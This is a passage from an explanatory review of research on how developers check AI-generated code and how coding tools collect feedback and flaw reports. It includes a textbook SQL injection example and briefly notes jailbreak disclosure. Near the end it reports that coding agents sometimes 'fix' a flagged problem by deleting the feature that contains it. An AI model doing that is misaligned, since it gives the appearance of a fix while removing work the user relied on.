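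One wrong line in five is a lot, although the error rate in Gros and Devanbu's data was even higher, since their counts imply that the repairs changed about 30% of the tokens in GPT-4o's code. Suppose instead that 20 lines in 1,000 are wrong and the tool again marks 20. With the same skill, at most 9 of the marks would be right. In that best case, a reviewer could find nearly half the errors by checking 2% of the code, which would save a great deal of searching, but 11 errors would remain among the 980 unmarked lines, which would look safe.

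### Would developers check better with such estimates?

There seems to be no published experiment in which developers used calibrated, line-by-line estimates from a current model. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested Codex, an older model. Gros and Devanbu tested their estimates on code without showing them to anyone.

Even when a tool accurately marks a line as likely to be wrong, the developer still has to decide whether it is, and may find it hard to tell. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements in the code about what should be true when it runs. Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

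The closest user test combined marks with help making that decision. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that highlights a few important choices in a completion. Clicking on one shows other code the model could have written there, with a short explanation of how each option differs.

HiLDe chooses which tokens to highlight by first measuring how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. A second model then rates how much each alternative would change the program. HiLDe removes the highlight if the alternatives are only different variable names, but keeps it if one of them is a safer way to store a password. The researchers added this step because highlighting all uncertain tokens had overwhelmed people in early trials, and because models often gave a high probability to popular but unsuitable library functions.

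Eighteen people, 16 of them students, did two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Their code had 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe (an average of 2.67 compared with 3.89). They also took about twice as long to accept a suggestion (76 seconds compared with 36).

The experiment can't show how much of this came from the highlights. For one task, the ordinary assistant suggested only an insecure way of protecting passwords, and everyone who used it submitted an insecure solution. A highlight might have made them suspicious, but it couldn't have shown them what to use instead. HiLDe listed better functions by name. Participants were about equally confident in their solutions with either assistant, so their confidence matched the security of their code better only because the code was more secure.

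In the folder task that Anaya González and colleagues borrowed from Perry's study, many participants with HiLDe picked an alternative that stopped the two-dots trick, but none of them blocked a link inside the folder that pointed to a file outside it. One participant using the ordinary assistant fixed both weaknesses after looking up the documentation.

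## Which other designs make people check better?

People follow wrong AI advice less often if they have to think before seeing the advice, or if an explanation lets them spot the mistake quickly. But both findings come from experiments with meals and mazes, not code. Companies have used records from hundreds of programmers to test filters that hide unwanted completions, but they measured what developers accepted, not whether the code was correct. Two displays that make code easier to inspect have been tested only in small experiments, with 16 and 17 participants.

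### Thinking before accepting

A tool can deliberately make its suggestions harder to accept. It could withhold its answer until the developer has written their own, impose a delay, or require a reason for every approval. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes partly from medicine, where a doctor might have to work through a checklist before settling on a diagnosis.

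*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then picked a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both choices and gave reasons for the replacement, but it got the main source of carbohydrate wrong in a quarter of the meals.

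The ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately. The forcing designs showed it only after people had given their own answer (which they could then revise), after a 30-second wait, or when people clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
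| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made the best choice of ingredient and replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference. Going by the averages, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it when the AI was right, so some of them probably overruled good advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another.

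People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they also liked and trusted these designs a little less, but those differences could be due to chance. The dislike was clearer among people who said they enjoy hard thinking, but this group also showed the larger drop in following the AI's wrong choice, from 77% to 57%.

Even if forcing worked as well for code, it would take too much time to use everywhere. Suppose a 30-second delay made developers 16 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong completion, and each missed bug took up two hours. If 5% of completions were wrong, the delay would save an average of 58 seconds per completion, more than the 30 seconds it takes, but if 1% were wrong, it would save only 12. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For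 code, that requires an estimate of which completions are doubtful, and uncertainty highlights still provide only a rough one.

The best-developed forcing designs for programming come from teaching. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues built seven and tested them with 82 students from intermediate programming courses (*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, 2024). In one, students had to put scrambled lines of the AI's code in order. In another, the AI added errors on purpose and students had to find them.

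The researchers refined two of the designs and tested them with another 42 students. In the most successful design, the assistant asked students what the program should do at each step before revealing the line that did it. Students judged their ability to write similar code alone more accurately with this design than when the assistant showed them code with an explanation, and they reported no greater mental load.

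That experiment was about learning, so it doesn't show whether the questions would help a working developer catch a bug. That would depend largely on the question. If the assistant asked what the date line should do, the developer might answer "read the customer's date of birth" and accept the faulty code. Asking "Which years could these customers have been born in?" would probably expose the problem, but an assistant that knew to ask this might have avoided the bug when writing the code.

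*I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) found that engineers describing a coding agent's work mostly described the "happy path", the case in which nothing unusual happens. It recommends forcing designs as a remedy. But engineers required to give a reason before approval could easily write "looks fine", or give a sincere account of the happy path.

### Explanations that are easier to check than the task

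An explanation may help a developer see that a line is wrong, but it can also make the line more convincing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. One possible reason is that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

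Helena Vasconcelos, who also led the highlighted-token experiment, and her colleagues argue that many of those explanations took too much work to check. If reading an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people may skip both and accept the answer. An explanation should therefore help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

They tested this with mazes. A simulated AI picked one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first experiment saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

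The drawn route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit in the largest mazes (50 squares wide), but made no detectable difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. In a second experiment, a written version of the route ("left, up, right") worked less well than the drawing, and in the largest mazes it was no better than giving no explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The group was small, but the result suggests that people don't defer to an AI when they can see that it is wrong.

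People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. But paying for accuracy made no meaningful difference in the data-labelling experiment by Beck and colleagues, so higher stakes alone may not make people check.

Errors were much easier to spot in the maze experiments than in programming, because every wrong answer came with a route that visibly broke the rules. An explanation of code may itself be false. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), participants had to write a program that found the most common pair of letters in a text and settled ties alphabetically. One participant chose a suggestion partly because its opening comment described the tie rule. The code didn't follow that rule, and the participant submitted an incorrect program.

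An explanation can also be accurate without helping the developer check the code. "Reads a day, a month and a two-digit year" correctly describes the date line, but the developer would still have to know how Python chooses the century. An example such as "14/05/62 becomes 14 May 2062" takes a second to check, and anyone who knows the customers can see the mistake.

### Hiding suggestions that developers would reject

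A tool can also save developers' attention by showing them fewer completions. They reject most of them, and reading each one takes time, so several companies have built filters that predict which completions a developer would accept and hide some of the rest.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, set out when a completion is worth showing. Let V be the time it takes to read it, L the time spent waiting for it, W the time the developer would need to write the code by hand, and E the time needed to edit the completion after accepting it. Showing it saves time on average only if the probability of acceptance is above

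P* = (V + L) / (W − E)

Suppose a completion appears instantly and takes 6 seconds to read. Writing the code takes 40 seconds and editing the completion takes 10, so editing instead of writing saves 30 seconds. The threshold is therefore 6/30, or 20%. At a 50% chance of acceptance, showing the completion saves 9 seconds on average, and at 10% it wastes 3.

The researchers couldn't estimate these times well from Copilot's logs, so their filter uses only the probability of acceptance. The tool first runs a model on the developer's code and recent actions, and may skip requesting a completion based on the result. If the result is inconclusive, the tool generates a completion and uses a second model to determine whether to show it.

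In a test on past records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, the filter could have hidden 25.3% of the completions that Copilot had shown, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. A stricter setting could have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. Programmers accepted only 22.5% of all completions, though, so the stricter setting would have hidden about a fifth of the ones they accepted.

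By these figures, the stricter setting would have raised the acceptance rate to about 38%. Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, which they expect to be too high. Their formula undercounts the accepted completions that the filter would hide. GitHub has since built a minimal version of the filter into Copilot.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy for a newer filter. The study covered 66,329 suggestions to developers at a large technology company. On later suggestions kept out of training, the new filter correctly predicted acceptance or rejection 97.3% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the company's existing filter. But developers accepted only about one in ten of these suggestions, so a filter that hid everything would have been right about 90% of the time. The new filter would have hidden about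 one in seven of the suggestions that developers accepted.

JetBrains, which makes code editors, has tested its completion filter on live users. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter raised the acceptance rate by 47% in Java, 33% in Python and 48% in Kotlin. The share of developers' code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, though these falls could be due to chance. A filter can raise the acceptance rate by hiding completions, even if developers accept fewer in total.

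### Predicted acceptance is not predicted correctness

None of these tests measured whether the accepted code was correct. A filter trained on acceptance learns to hide suggestions that developers would reject anyway, including those with mistakes they would notice, but it doesn't learn to hide mistakes they would miss. The date line is short and conventional, and it works on the example in front of the developer, so a filter would probably show it.

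Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions. The developer rejects 70 and accepts 30, and 3 of the accepted ones contain a hidden bug. A filter that hides 40 of the suggestions the developer would have rejected raises the acceptance rate from 30% to 50%, but the developer still accepts the same 3 bugs.

The model by Jiang and colleagues shows that acceptance can have little to do with correctness. Its two most important inputs are the code editor's version and the share of suggestions the developer has recently accepted. None of its twelve inputs describes the suggested code, so it would make the same prediction for the faulty date line and for a corrected one.

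Whether developers accept a suggestion also depends on what they are doing at that moment. In an earlier study, Mozannar's team asked 21 programmers to label their own activity, such as thinking about the code or checking a suggestion. A model given these labels predicted acceptance with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for a model without them.

The formula for P* also leaves out bugs. In the example above, an accepted completion saved 30 seconds of writing. If accepted completions contained hidden bugs one percentage point more often than the developer's own code, and each bug took two hours to deal with, the extra bugs would waste an average of 72 seconds per accepted completion. Such a completion wouldn't be worth showing even if the developer were certain to accept it.

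Using acceptance to choose between suggestions can also favor ones that are likely to be accepted but hardly help, such as a single token. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 Python problems and had a model choose how much of each to show, based on the predicted chance of acceptance. Once the program already contained a line or more of the solution, the model showed only the next token in at least 40 of the problems. Training the code-writing model on the same signal can teach it to suggest nothing.

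Filters could still improve checking indirectly if developers gave the remaining suggestions the attention they saved. That would need its own test, since filtering out routine prompts did not make people stricter in Yan's experiment.

### Seeing what the code does

The quickest way to expose the date bug is to run the line on a customer born in 1962. Ferdowsi and colleagues built an editor that makes such runs nearly effortless. It uses live programming, which shows the values of variables beside each line and updates them as the code changes.

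They tested it with 17 people, 15 of them students. Eight had the live values, and the other nine had to press a button to run the code and add print statements to see intermediate values. Both groups chose among the same five AI suggestions for each of two tasks. None of the suggestions for the letter-pair task was fully correct.

All six failures to judge the suggestions properly came from the group without live values. Three people accepted a program that handled ties wrongly, and three ran out of time on the other task, which involved statistics about dogs. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.206 for each task), but the recordings suggest a possible explanation. One of the three who missed the tie problem never ran the code. The other two ran it once and saw a plausible answer, but didn't notice that two letter pairs had the same count. People with the live display could see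 those counts beside the code.

People with live values also spent less time reading the list of suggestions. In the statistics task, they had it in focus 14% of the time, compared with 30% for the others.

Live values make running code easy, but someone still has to choose the input. If the test used 14/05/87, the display would show a correct date in 1987, and the developer might still not think to try a date in 1962.

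### Records of where code came from and how the tool tested it

An agent often reports only that all tests pass. Listing the tests' inputs and outputs would be more useful. If the only birthdays listed were in 1987 and 1999, a developer who knows the customers would notice that the tests had covered nobody over sixty. Generated tests could help in the same way if the tool presented them as examples to inspect.

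A provenance display shows where a piece of code came from, such as the prompt behind it or the files the agent read first. Suppose the agent had opened only the first twenty rows of the spreadsheet, and all of those customers were born in the 1980s. A note beside the date function that the agent had read only those rows would give the reviewer a reason to look at the rest. Reviewers might well use such notes. Some reviewers in the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues used the prompts they were shown, but it isn't known whether the prompts helped them find bugs.

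Evidence from a tool can also be wrong, and a false assurance may be more dangerous than a false alarm. Liu and Gao gave language models notes to use when auditing C and C++ functions, including some notes they had fabricated. When a note wrongly stated that a missing safety check was present, the share of real vulnerabilities the models detected fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that wrongly reported a check as missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it.

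Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing which notes had failed, recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. The gain for a second model was half as large and could be due to chance. People may behave differently from the models, but "all tests pass" is also an assurance, and it gives a reviewer nothing specific to look for.

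### A map of the affected code

In a larger program, a developer may understand a change and still not know what else depends on it. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built an editor that displays a map of the program beside the conversation with a coding agent. Boxes stand for the main things the program does, and labelled arrows show how they work together. The map highlights the parts the agent has just changed.

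Sixteen people used the same agent to add features to an existing program, eight with the map and eight with only the chat. They then answered questions about how the program worked. On the features they had built, the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it, which is no real difference.

The map may have changed what people learned. Both groups earned 44 points in total on those questions, but the map group earned 37 of them for knowing how parts of the program relate, compared with 27 in the other group. The group without the map earned more points for knowing exactly where code was. A language model graded the answers, and no human checked the grades.

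The clearest difference was in how much people slowed down after the first task. People without the map took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while people with it took only 0.4 minutes longer. Chou and colleagues suggest that the map helped people apply what they had understood in one task to the next.

It is less clear whether the map helped them check. Every participant passed all the tests supplied with the tasks, so there was little chance to see who would catch a mistake. Map users reported slightly less trust in the agent, but nothing shows that their trust was better calibrated. After 9 of the 19 updates that marked affected parts, they looked at one of those parts before their next request. All eight admitted to accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

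For the date function, a map could show that customer records feed into insurance quotes. The developer would then see that a mistake could be expensive and have a good reason to spend longer on the check, although the map wouldn't reveal the wrong century. A language model draws the map from the code, so it could also leave out an arrow.

### Undo makes mistakes cheaper, and checks too

Undo lets a developer try a change and reverse it if it fails. *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that Copilot users rolled back changes with undo and compared the old code with the new. That comparison can be a useful check, but undo alone doesn't help anyone notice a problem.

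Easy undo could even lead people to check less. This is sometimes sensible, because a check matters less when a missed bug is easy to fix. But the bug has to surface while undoing it is still easy, as it may when a program crashes at once. The date bug may surface months later, too late for undo to repair the customer database.

### Comparing the designs

The designs differ in the mistakes they address and in how much work they leave to the developer:

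| Design | Error it targets | Evidence | Effort for the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering first, waiting, or asking to see the suggestion | Accepting wrong advice without thinking | Meals: people followed wrong advice less often, with no overall gain | Extra thought or waiting at each decision |
| Explanations that expose mistakes | Accepting an answer because checking it is hard | Mazes: fewer wrong answers accepted in the largest mazes only | Little, if the mistake is visible at a glance |
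| Filters based on predicted acceptance | Interruptions from unwanted suggestions | Code: higher acceptance rates in live tests, correctness not measured | Almost none, but some useful suggestions disappear |
| Live values beside the code | Misjudging what the code does | Code: all six failures occurred without the display, which could be chance | Choosing inputs and reading the values |
| Test records and provenance | Taking a pass as proof, or missing what the agent never looked at | Code: some reviewers used the prompt, effect on bugs not measured | Reading the record and spotting what is absent |
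| Map of affected code | Overlooking what else a change affects | Code: steadier pace and similar comprehension scores, error-catching not tested | Learning and consulting another display |
| Undo | Being stuck with a mistake after noticing it | Code: people use it, effect on checking not measured | Little, until the change has effects outside the code |

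## How should a tool let users flag bad output?

A tool should accept a flag in one click, then let the user add a category, an explanation and a test. It should also show the user exactly what it will send. Serious flaws need a separate route, where someone reads and answers each report. None of the studies below compares flagging designs for code, so this advice is based on what a model's maker can do with each kind of flag, and on evidence that few people flag anything.

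### A query that works for Smith

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a function that looks up customers by surname. The assistant writes:

```python
def find_customers(surname):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

This works for Smith. But if a visitor to the website types `' OR '1'='1` into the search box, the condition becomes "the surname is empty, or 1 equals 1". The second half is always true, so the site returns every customer. Programmers call this SQL injection because the visitor's text becomes part of a command written in the SQL language. The usual fix is to write `surname = ?` in the query and pass the surname separately, so that the database treats it only as a value.

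The developer might first notice the problem when a search for O'Brien crashes because the apostrophe ends the quoted name too early. If they press thumbs-down, the model's maker learns that one user disliked one answer, but not whether the reason was the crash, the security hole or the coding style.

The category "insecure" is more useful, because an engineer can collect all the flags with that label and see which languages they involve. The label doesn't identify the security hole, though, and the developer may have meant that the code contained a password. A developer who saw only the crash would probably choose "incorrect" instead.

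A third developer might send the prompt, the code and a failing test:

```python
def test_search_does_not_leak():
    assert find_customers("' OR '1'='1") == []
```

No customer has that surname, so the function should return an empty list. The faulty version returns every customer and fails the test, while the repaired one passes. The model's maker can confirm the fault in seconds, then give the model the same prompt 100 times and run the test on each answer. The number of failures shows whether the model makes this mistake often (40 failures, say) or rarely (only one). The maker can also run the same test on the next model.

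The prompt matters because the developer may have told the assistant to copy the style of older code with the same flaw. Someone also has to check the test, since a developer can be wrong about what the result should be.

| Flag | What the maker learns | What the maker still has to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-down | One user disliked this answer | Whether anything is wrong, and what |
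| Category "insecure" | The user suspects a security problem | Which problem, and whether it is real |
| Prompt, code and failing test | How to reproduce the fault | How often the model makes it, and who else has it |

Companies that use a language model to sort users' reports could lose some of the information in them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that models resolved 9% to 32% more cases with users' feedback than without it. But a second model that compared the two versions often picked the one written without feedback. The second model tended to misjudge the cases the first couldn't fix alone, which may well be the ones where a user's report is most valuable.

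### What can the user point at?

A flag is easier to act on when it covers less code. If a pull request has 600 lines and one contains a query vulnerable to injection, a thumbs-down on the whole pull request means an engineer has to search all 600. GitHub has thumbs buttons on pull requests by Copilot's agent, on the agent's individual comments, and on each comment Copilot leaves when it reviews code. Claude Code's `/feedback` command sends the whole conversation, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* as of May 2026, so the user has to explain which part went wrong.

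Some complaints concern the whole session. If an agent keeps forgetting an instruction, there may be no single bad line to flag. Other complaints concern actions that the diff won't show, such as deleting a database table. A flag on such an action should record the command and what it changed.

Missed issues are harder to flag than bad comments. If Copilot reviews the pull request and overlooks the injectable query, the developer has no comment to rate. This gap is large, since many of the Microsoft developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues said AI reviewers often miss important issues. A tool could close it by letting the developer select any line and report that the review should have mentioned it.

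### How much should the tool ask?

Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, examined the reporting buttons on social media sites and called flags "a thin form of communication". On the video service Vine, a user could report a post with one click but couldn't give a reason or withdraw the report. The Guardian's comment pages required users to explain their reports. YouTube had menus of categories, a field for the time in the video and room for 500 characters of text.

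Longer menus only partly help, because the company chooses the categories to suit how it handles complaints. Flickr sorted photos by how explicit they were, so a user could report that a photo had the wrong rating but not that it should come down. Similarly, if a coding tool's menu offered only "incorrect", "too slow" and "offensive", the developer reporting the injectable query would have to choose "incorrect", even though the function returns the right customers for almost every search.

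A category also records the reporter's opinion, which can be wrong or have another motive. Crawford and Gillespie describe how several Facebook users flagged a picture of two men kissing in a British soap opera as graphic sexual content. Facebook removed it, then put it back and apologised. A developer might likewise mark a correct but irritating review comment as "incorrect" to get rid of it.

In August 2026, GitHub (2026) added three reasons that a developer can give when closing a Copilot review comment: "Addressed", "Won't fix" and "Incorrect". This is a good time to ask for feedback, because the developer has just thought about the comment and is closing it anyway. But "Won't fix" could mean either that the comment was trivial, which is a reason for Copilot to make fewer like it, or that it was right but the team has no time to fix the problem.

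In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts about a form for reporting flaws in AI systems. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on. A coding tool can ease this conflict by filling in most of the form. It already has the prompt, the code, the model's name and any error message, so the developer only needs to check them and add a sentence.

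### When should it ask?

A button that is always there collects reports from people who have noticed a problem and care enough to report it. A survey shown to a random sample of users can also reach people who would never press the button. Claude Code sometimes asks, "How is Claude doing this session?", and a company can set the probability that its developers see the question.

Either way, the tool may ask too early. The developer with the injectable query could rate the session highly because the search works, then learn about the vulnerability from a security test two months later. By then the transcript may be gone, since Claude Code keeps transcripts on the developer's computer for only 30 days by default. Faults found late would be easier to flag if the tool stored a small record with each change, such as the prompt and the model version, for as long as the code was in use.

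### Few people flag, and they are not typical

The number of flags depends on three things:

flags = faulty outputs × chance that a user notices × chance that they report it

A low number of flags might mean that the code is good or that its faults are hard to see. Suppose an assistant writes 200 queries open to injection attacks. If developers notice 10% of them and report 5% of those they notice, the tool's maker gets one flag. It would also get one flag from 2,000 such queries if developers noticed only 1% and reported them at the same rate. The developers Mousavi and colleagues studied rarely thought to ask Copilot about security, so few of them would probably have flagged a security flaw.

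In practice, users rarely flag output. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of records from 372 Google developers who used an AI chat in the company's code editor. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so even if each belonged to a different developer, at least two-thirds never rated anything.

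The same developers complained far more often in the chat itself. An automatic classifier labeled about 7% of the turns, or some 2,500 messages, as negative. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 85% of the classifier's negative labels. Nam and colleagues attribute the low number of ratings to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Developers probably also prefer the chat because typing "this still crashes" may get them a fix within a minute, while a thumbs-down gets them nothing.

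People who rate output also differ from people who don't. In a discussion summarised by ZenML, a machine-learning software company, members of the team behind Cursor, an AI code editor, said that thumbs ratings over-represent the people who give them and may not reflect whether the task succeeded.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe how far off the ratings can be. In one deployed system, 34% of ratings were positive, but after correcting for who had responded, they estimated that 83% of answers were good. Let q be the share of answers that are good, a the chance that a user rates a good answer, and b the chance that a user rates a bad one. If everyone who rates does so honestly,

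share of positive ratings = q × a / [q × a + (1 − q) × b]

With q = 0.83, the result is 34% when b is about 9.5 times a. For example, out of 10,000 answers, users might rate 83 of the 8,300 good ones and about 160 of the 1,700 bad ones.

The maker sees the 34% but not a or b. If users were equally likely to rate good and bad answers, the true share of good answers would be 34%. If they were three times as likely to rate bad answers, it would be 61%. Collecting more ratings wouldn't show which figure is correct.

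Morandi and Viswanathan tested their correction on a public dataset with simulated ratings, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. Given rough information about how often users leave each kind of rating, the correction was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, while the plain average was off by 25 to 43. Similar methods without that information were off by 22 to 33 points.

A random survey reduces the problem only if most people answer it, and the answers have their own bias. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) interviewed people after they had chatted with a model and also asked them for a rating. The ratings were much more favorable than the interviews, and the two correlated only weakly. Some of the gap may come from the AI that scored the interviews, and the chats were general rather than coding sessions. Still, a tool maker's surveys could plausibly bring in too much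 praise even if its thumbs buttons bring in too many complaints.

Ratings still have some value. In the Google data, 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a clearly positive or negative message, and the two were significantly associated (a correlation of about 0.5, judging by the test result). Ratings can also help find examples to investigate, even when they are useless for estimating how often the tool is wrong.

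### What goes along with the flag

The prompt and code make a report useful, but the conversation they come from may also contain customers' names, a database password or code that the employer wants to keep secret. Ideally, the developer could see the whole report before sending it and cut it down to an example that reveals none of this, such as the failing test for the injectable query.

Developers can share a Claude Code conversation through the `/feedback` command or through a prompt that may appear after the session survey, and the two have different rules. If a developer agrees in the survey prompt to let Anthropic look at the transcript, Claude Code uploads it along with the transcripts of any helper agents and the raw session log. It first removes text that matches known patterns for keys and tokens, but it leaves source code and file contents unchanged, so a pasted customer list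 would be uploaded too.

| What the user shares | What the company receives | How long it keeps it | May it train models on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot feedback on a Business or Enterprise plan | Rating, plus any reason and comment | As long as its purpose requires | No |
| Claude Code `/feedback` on a commercial plan | Full conversation, including code | 5 years | Yes |
| Claude Code transcript after a survey | Transcripts and session log | Up to 6 months | No |

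jorgebalderas (2025) describes the retention rule for Copilot in *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog. Such rules can change substantially. In an earlier version of *Data usage*, Anthropic promised to keep feedback transcripts for only 30 days and not to train generative models on them.

A flag can also change what the tool's vendor may do with the rest of the session. By default, Anthropic doesn't train models on its commercial customers' chats and code, but reported feedback is an exception. A developer who sends `/feedback` to complain about one query could therefore be giving Anthropic permission on the employer's behalf. The employer can turn the command off, and it is off by default for companies that use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock.

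Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has allowed itself to train on prompts, accepted code and thumbs ratings from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users who haven't opted out. These users can't keep their code out of training just by avoiding the thumbs buttons. Anyone who had already refused an earlier data-collection setting stayed opted out, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

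Cursor's users can also give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and write comments. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser for software developers, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the company sorts these reports by the weakness they expose so that it can fix that weakness in later versions. Its own engineers, who use the models all day, also file reports, and they have a much stronger reason than most customers to write good ones.

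### Who reads it, and does the reporter hear back?

The developer's colleagues need to know about the injectable query first, because they could be about to put it on a live website. They won't see a flag that goes only to the vendor. Claude Code can send survey ratings to a company's own monitoring system instead of to Anthropic, but the security team wouldn't learn about the vulnerability from a session rating. When the tool sends the flag, it could also offer to open a ticket in the team's own tracker.

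Vendors use separate channels for some problems. GitHub takes feedback through thumbs ratings, comments and support tickets, but asks users to email offensive output to a safety address. Claude Code can turn a `/feedback` report into an issue in a public repository, where the reporter can follow it. That could suit a crash, but it would be a bad way to report a security hole, because others could read the report and exploit it.

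Most flags get little response. In 2014, Crawford and Gillespie noted that YouTube gave users almost no indication of what happened to a report. Facebook did better that year, with a page where users could see the status of each report and cancel it. When Crawford and Gillespie tried it informally, they got answers within 24 hours. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) shows a YouTube pop-up that thanks the user for flagging, and argues that platforms often design flags without enough thought for the people who rely on them.

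A coding tool could have a similar page. The vendor might reply that it had reproduced the fault, that it needed the prompt, or that a newer model passed the test. Replying individually to every thumbs-down would cost too much, but the vendor could at least answer everyone who sends a test.

At a minimum, the tool should stop repeating something the user has rejected. Otherwise, users have little reason to keep flagging bad output. As of September 2026, Copilot may repeat comments when it reviews a pull request again, even if the developer has resolved them or given them a thumbs-down. Replying to explain why a comment is wrong doesn't help either, because other people can see the reply but Copilot can't.

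### Serious flaws need another route

A developer can fix a query that is vulnerable to injection if an assistant wrote it only for them. But if the assistant writes the same query for everyone who uses a popular web framework, thousands of websites may have the same flaw, and an attacker who notices the pattern knows where to look. The report then has to reach someone who can act quickly and stay private until there is a fix.

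Security teams first triage reports, deciding which are real and most urgent. For the query, they would run the test, identify which models and products produce the fault, and judge its severity by how easily someone could exploit it and what data that would expose. They would then arrange a fix, warn others affected and agree with the reporter on when to publish.

A thumbs-down gives AI developers almost none of the information they need. The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted to know the model, its version, the reporter's location and how the reporter had reached the model. How the reporter reached it matters for code because programmers can use Claude on its website, through an API or inside Cursor, and the fault may come from the product around the model. Recipients of reports also wanted to know whether the reporter had made the flaw public or was about to, but only two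 of the 12 reporting systems surveyed included that question.

Those systems included forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as public databases and security agencies. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. Many researchers didn't know that the AI companies' reporting channels existed.

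In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies accept a standard flaw report, give outside researchers a way to disclose flaws, and set up a system for sharing flaws between providers, according to Wired's account as summarised by MIT News. Sharing matters because a flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models too. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a conscientious researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, which could take a day or more of filling in forms.

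To address this, they released FLARE-AI in July 2026, a free form that produces one report for many recipients. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those that apply. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs reporters who answer yes to the last question to the authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. For the injectable query, the answers might be no, yes and no, so the form would add questions about how an attacker could use it.

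A coding tool could build the same step into its flag menu. If a developer chose "insecure" and said that other people's code might have the same vulnerability, the tool could open the vendor's private security form with the prompt, code and test already filled in.

So far, companies have adopted only part of the 2025 proposal. A standard report now exists, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on its design. But at launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and reports to any others had to be sent another way. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. They tested early versions of the form with security researchers, who found confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, but they haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

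A month after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. They added that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

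## How do written comments steer an AI that writes code?

In a written comment, a developer can point to a line, explain what is wrong with it and say what to change. Coding agents often carry out precise comments correctly, but they sometimes remove a problem by deleting the feature that contains it, or break something else. Developers can also save a comment as a rule for later work, but agents don't always follow such rules, and a rule that suits one file can be wrong for another.

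### A place, a reason and a wanted change

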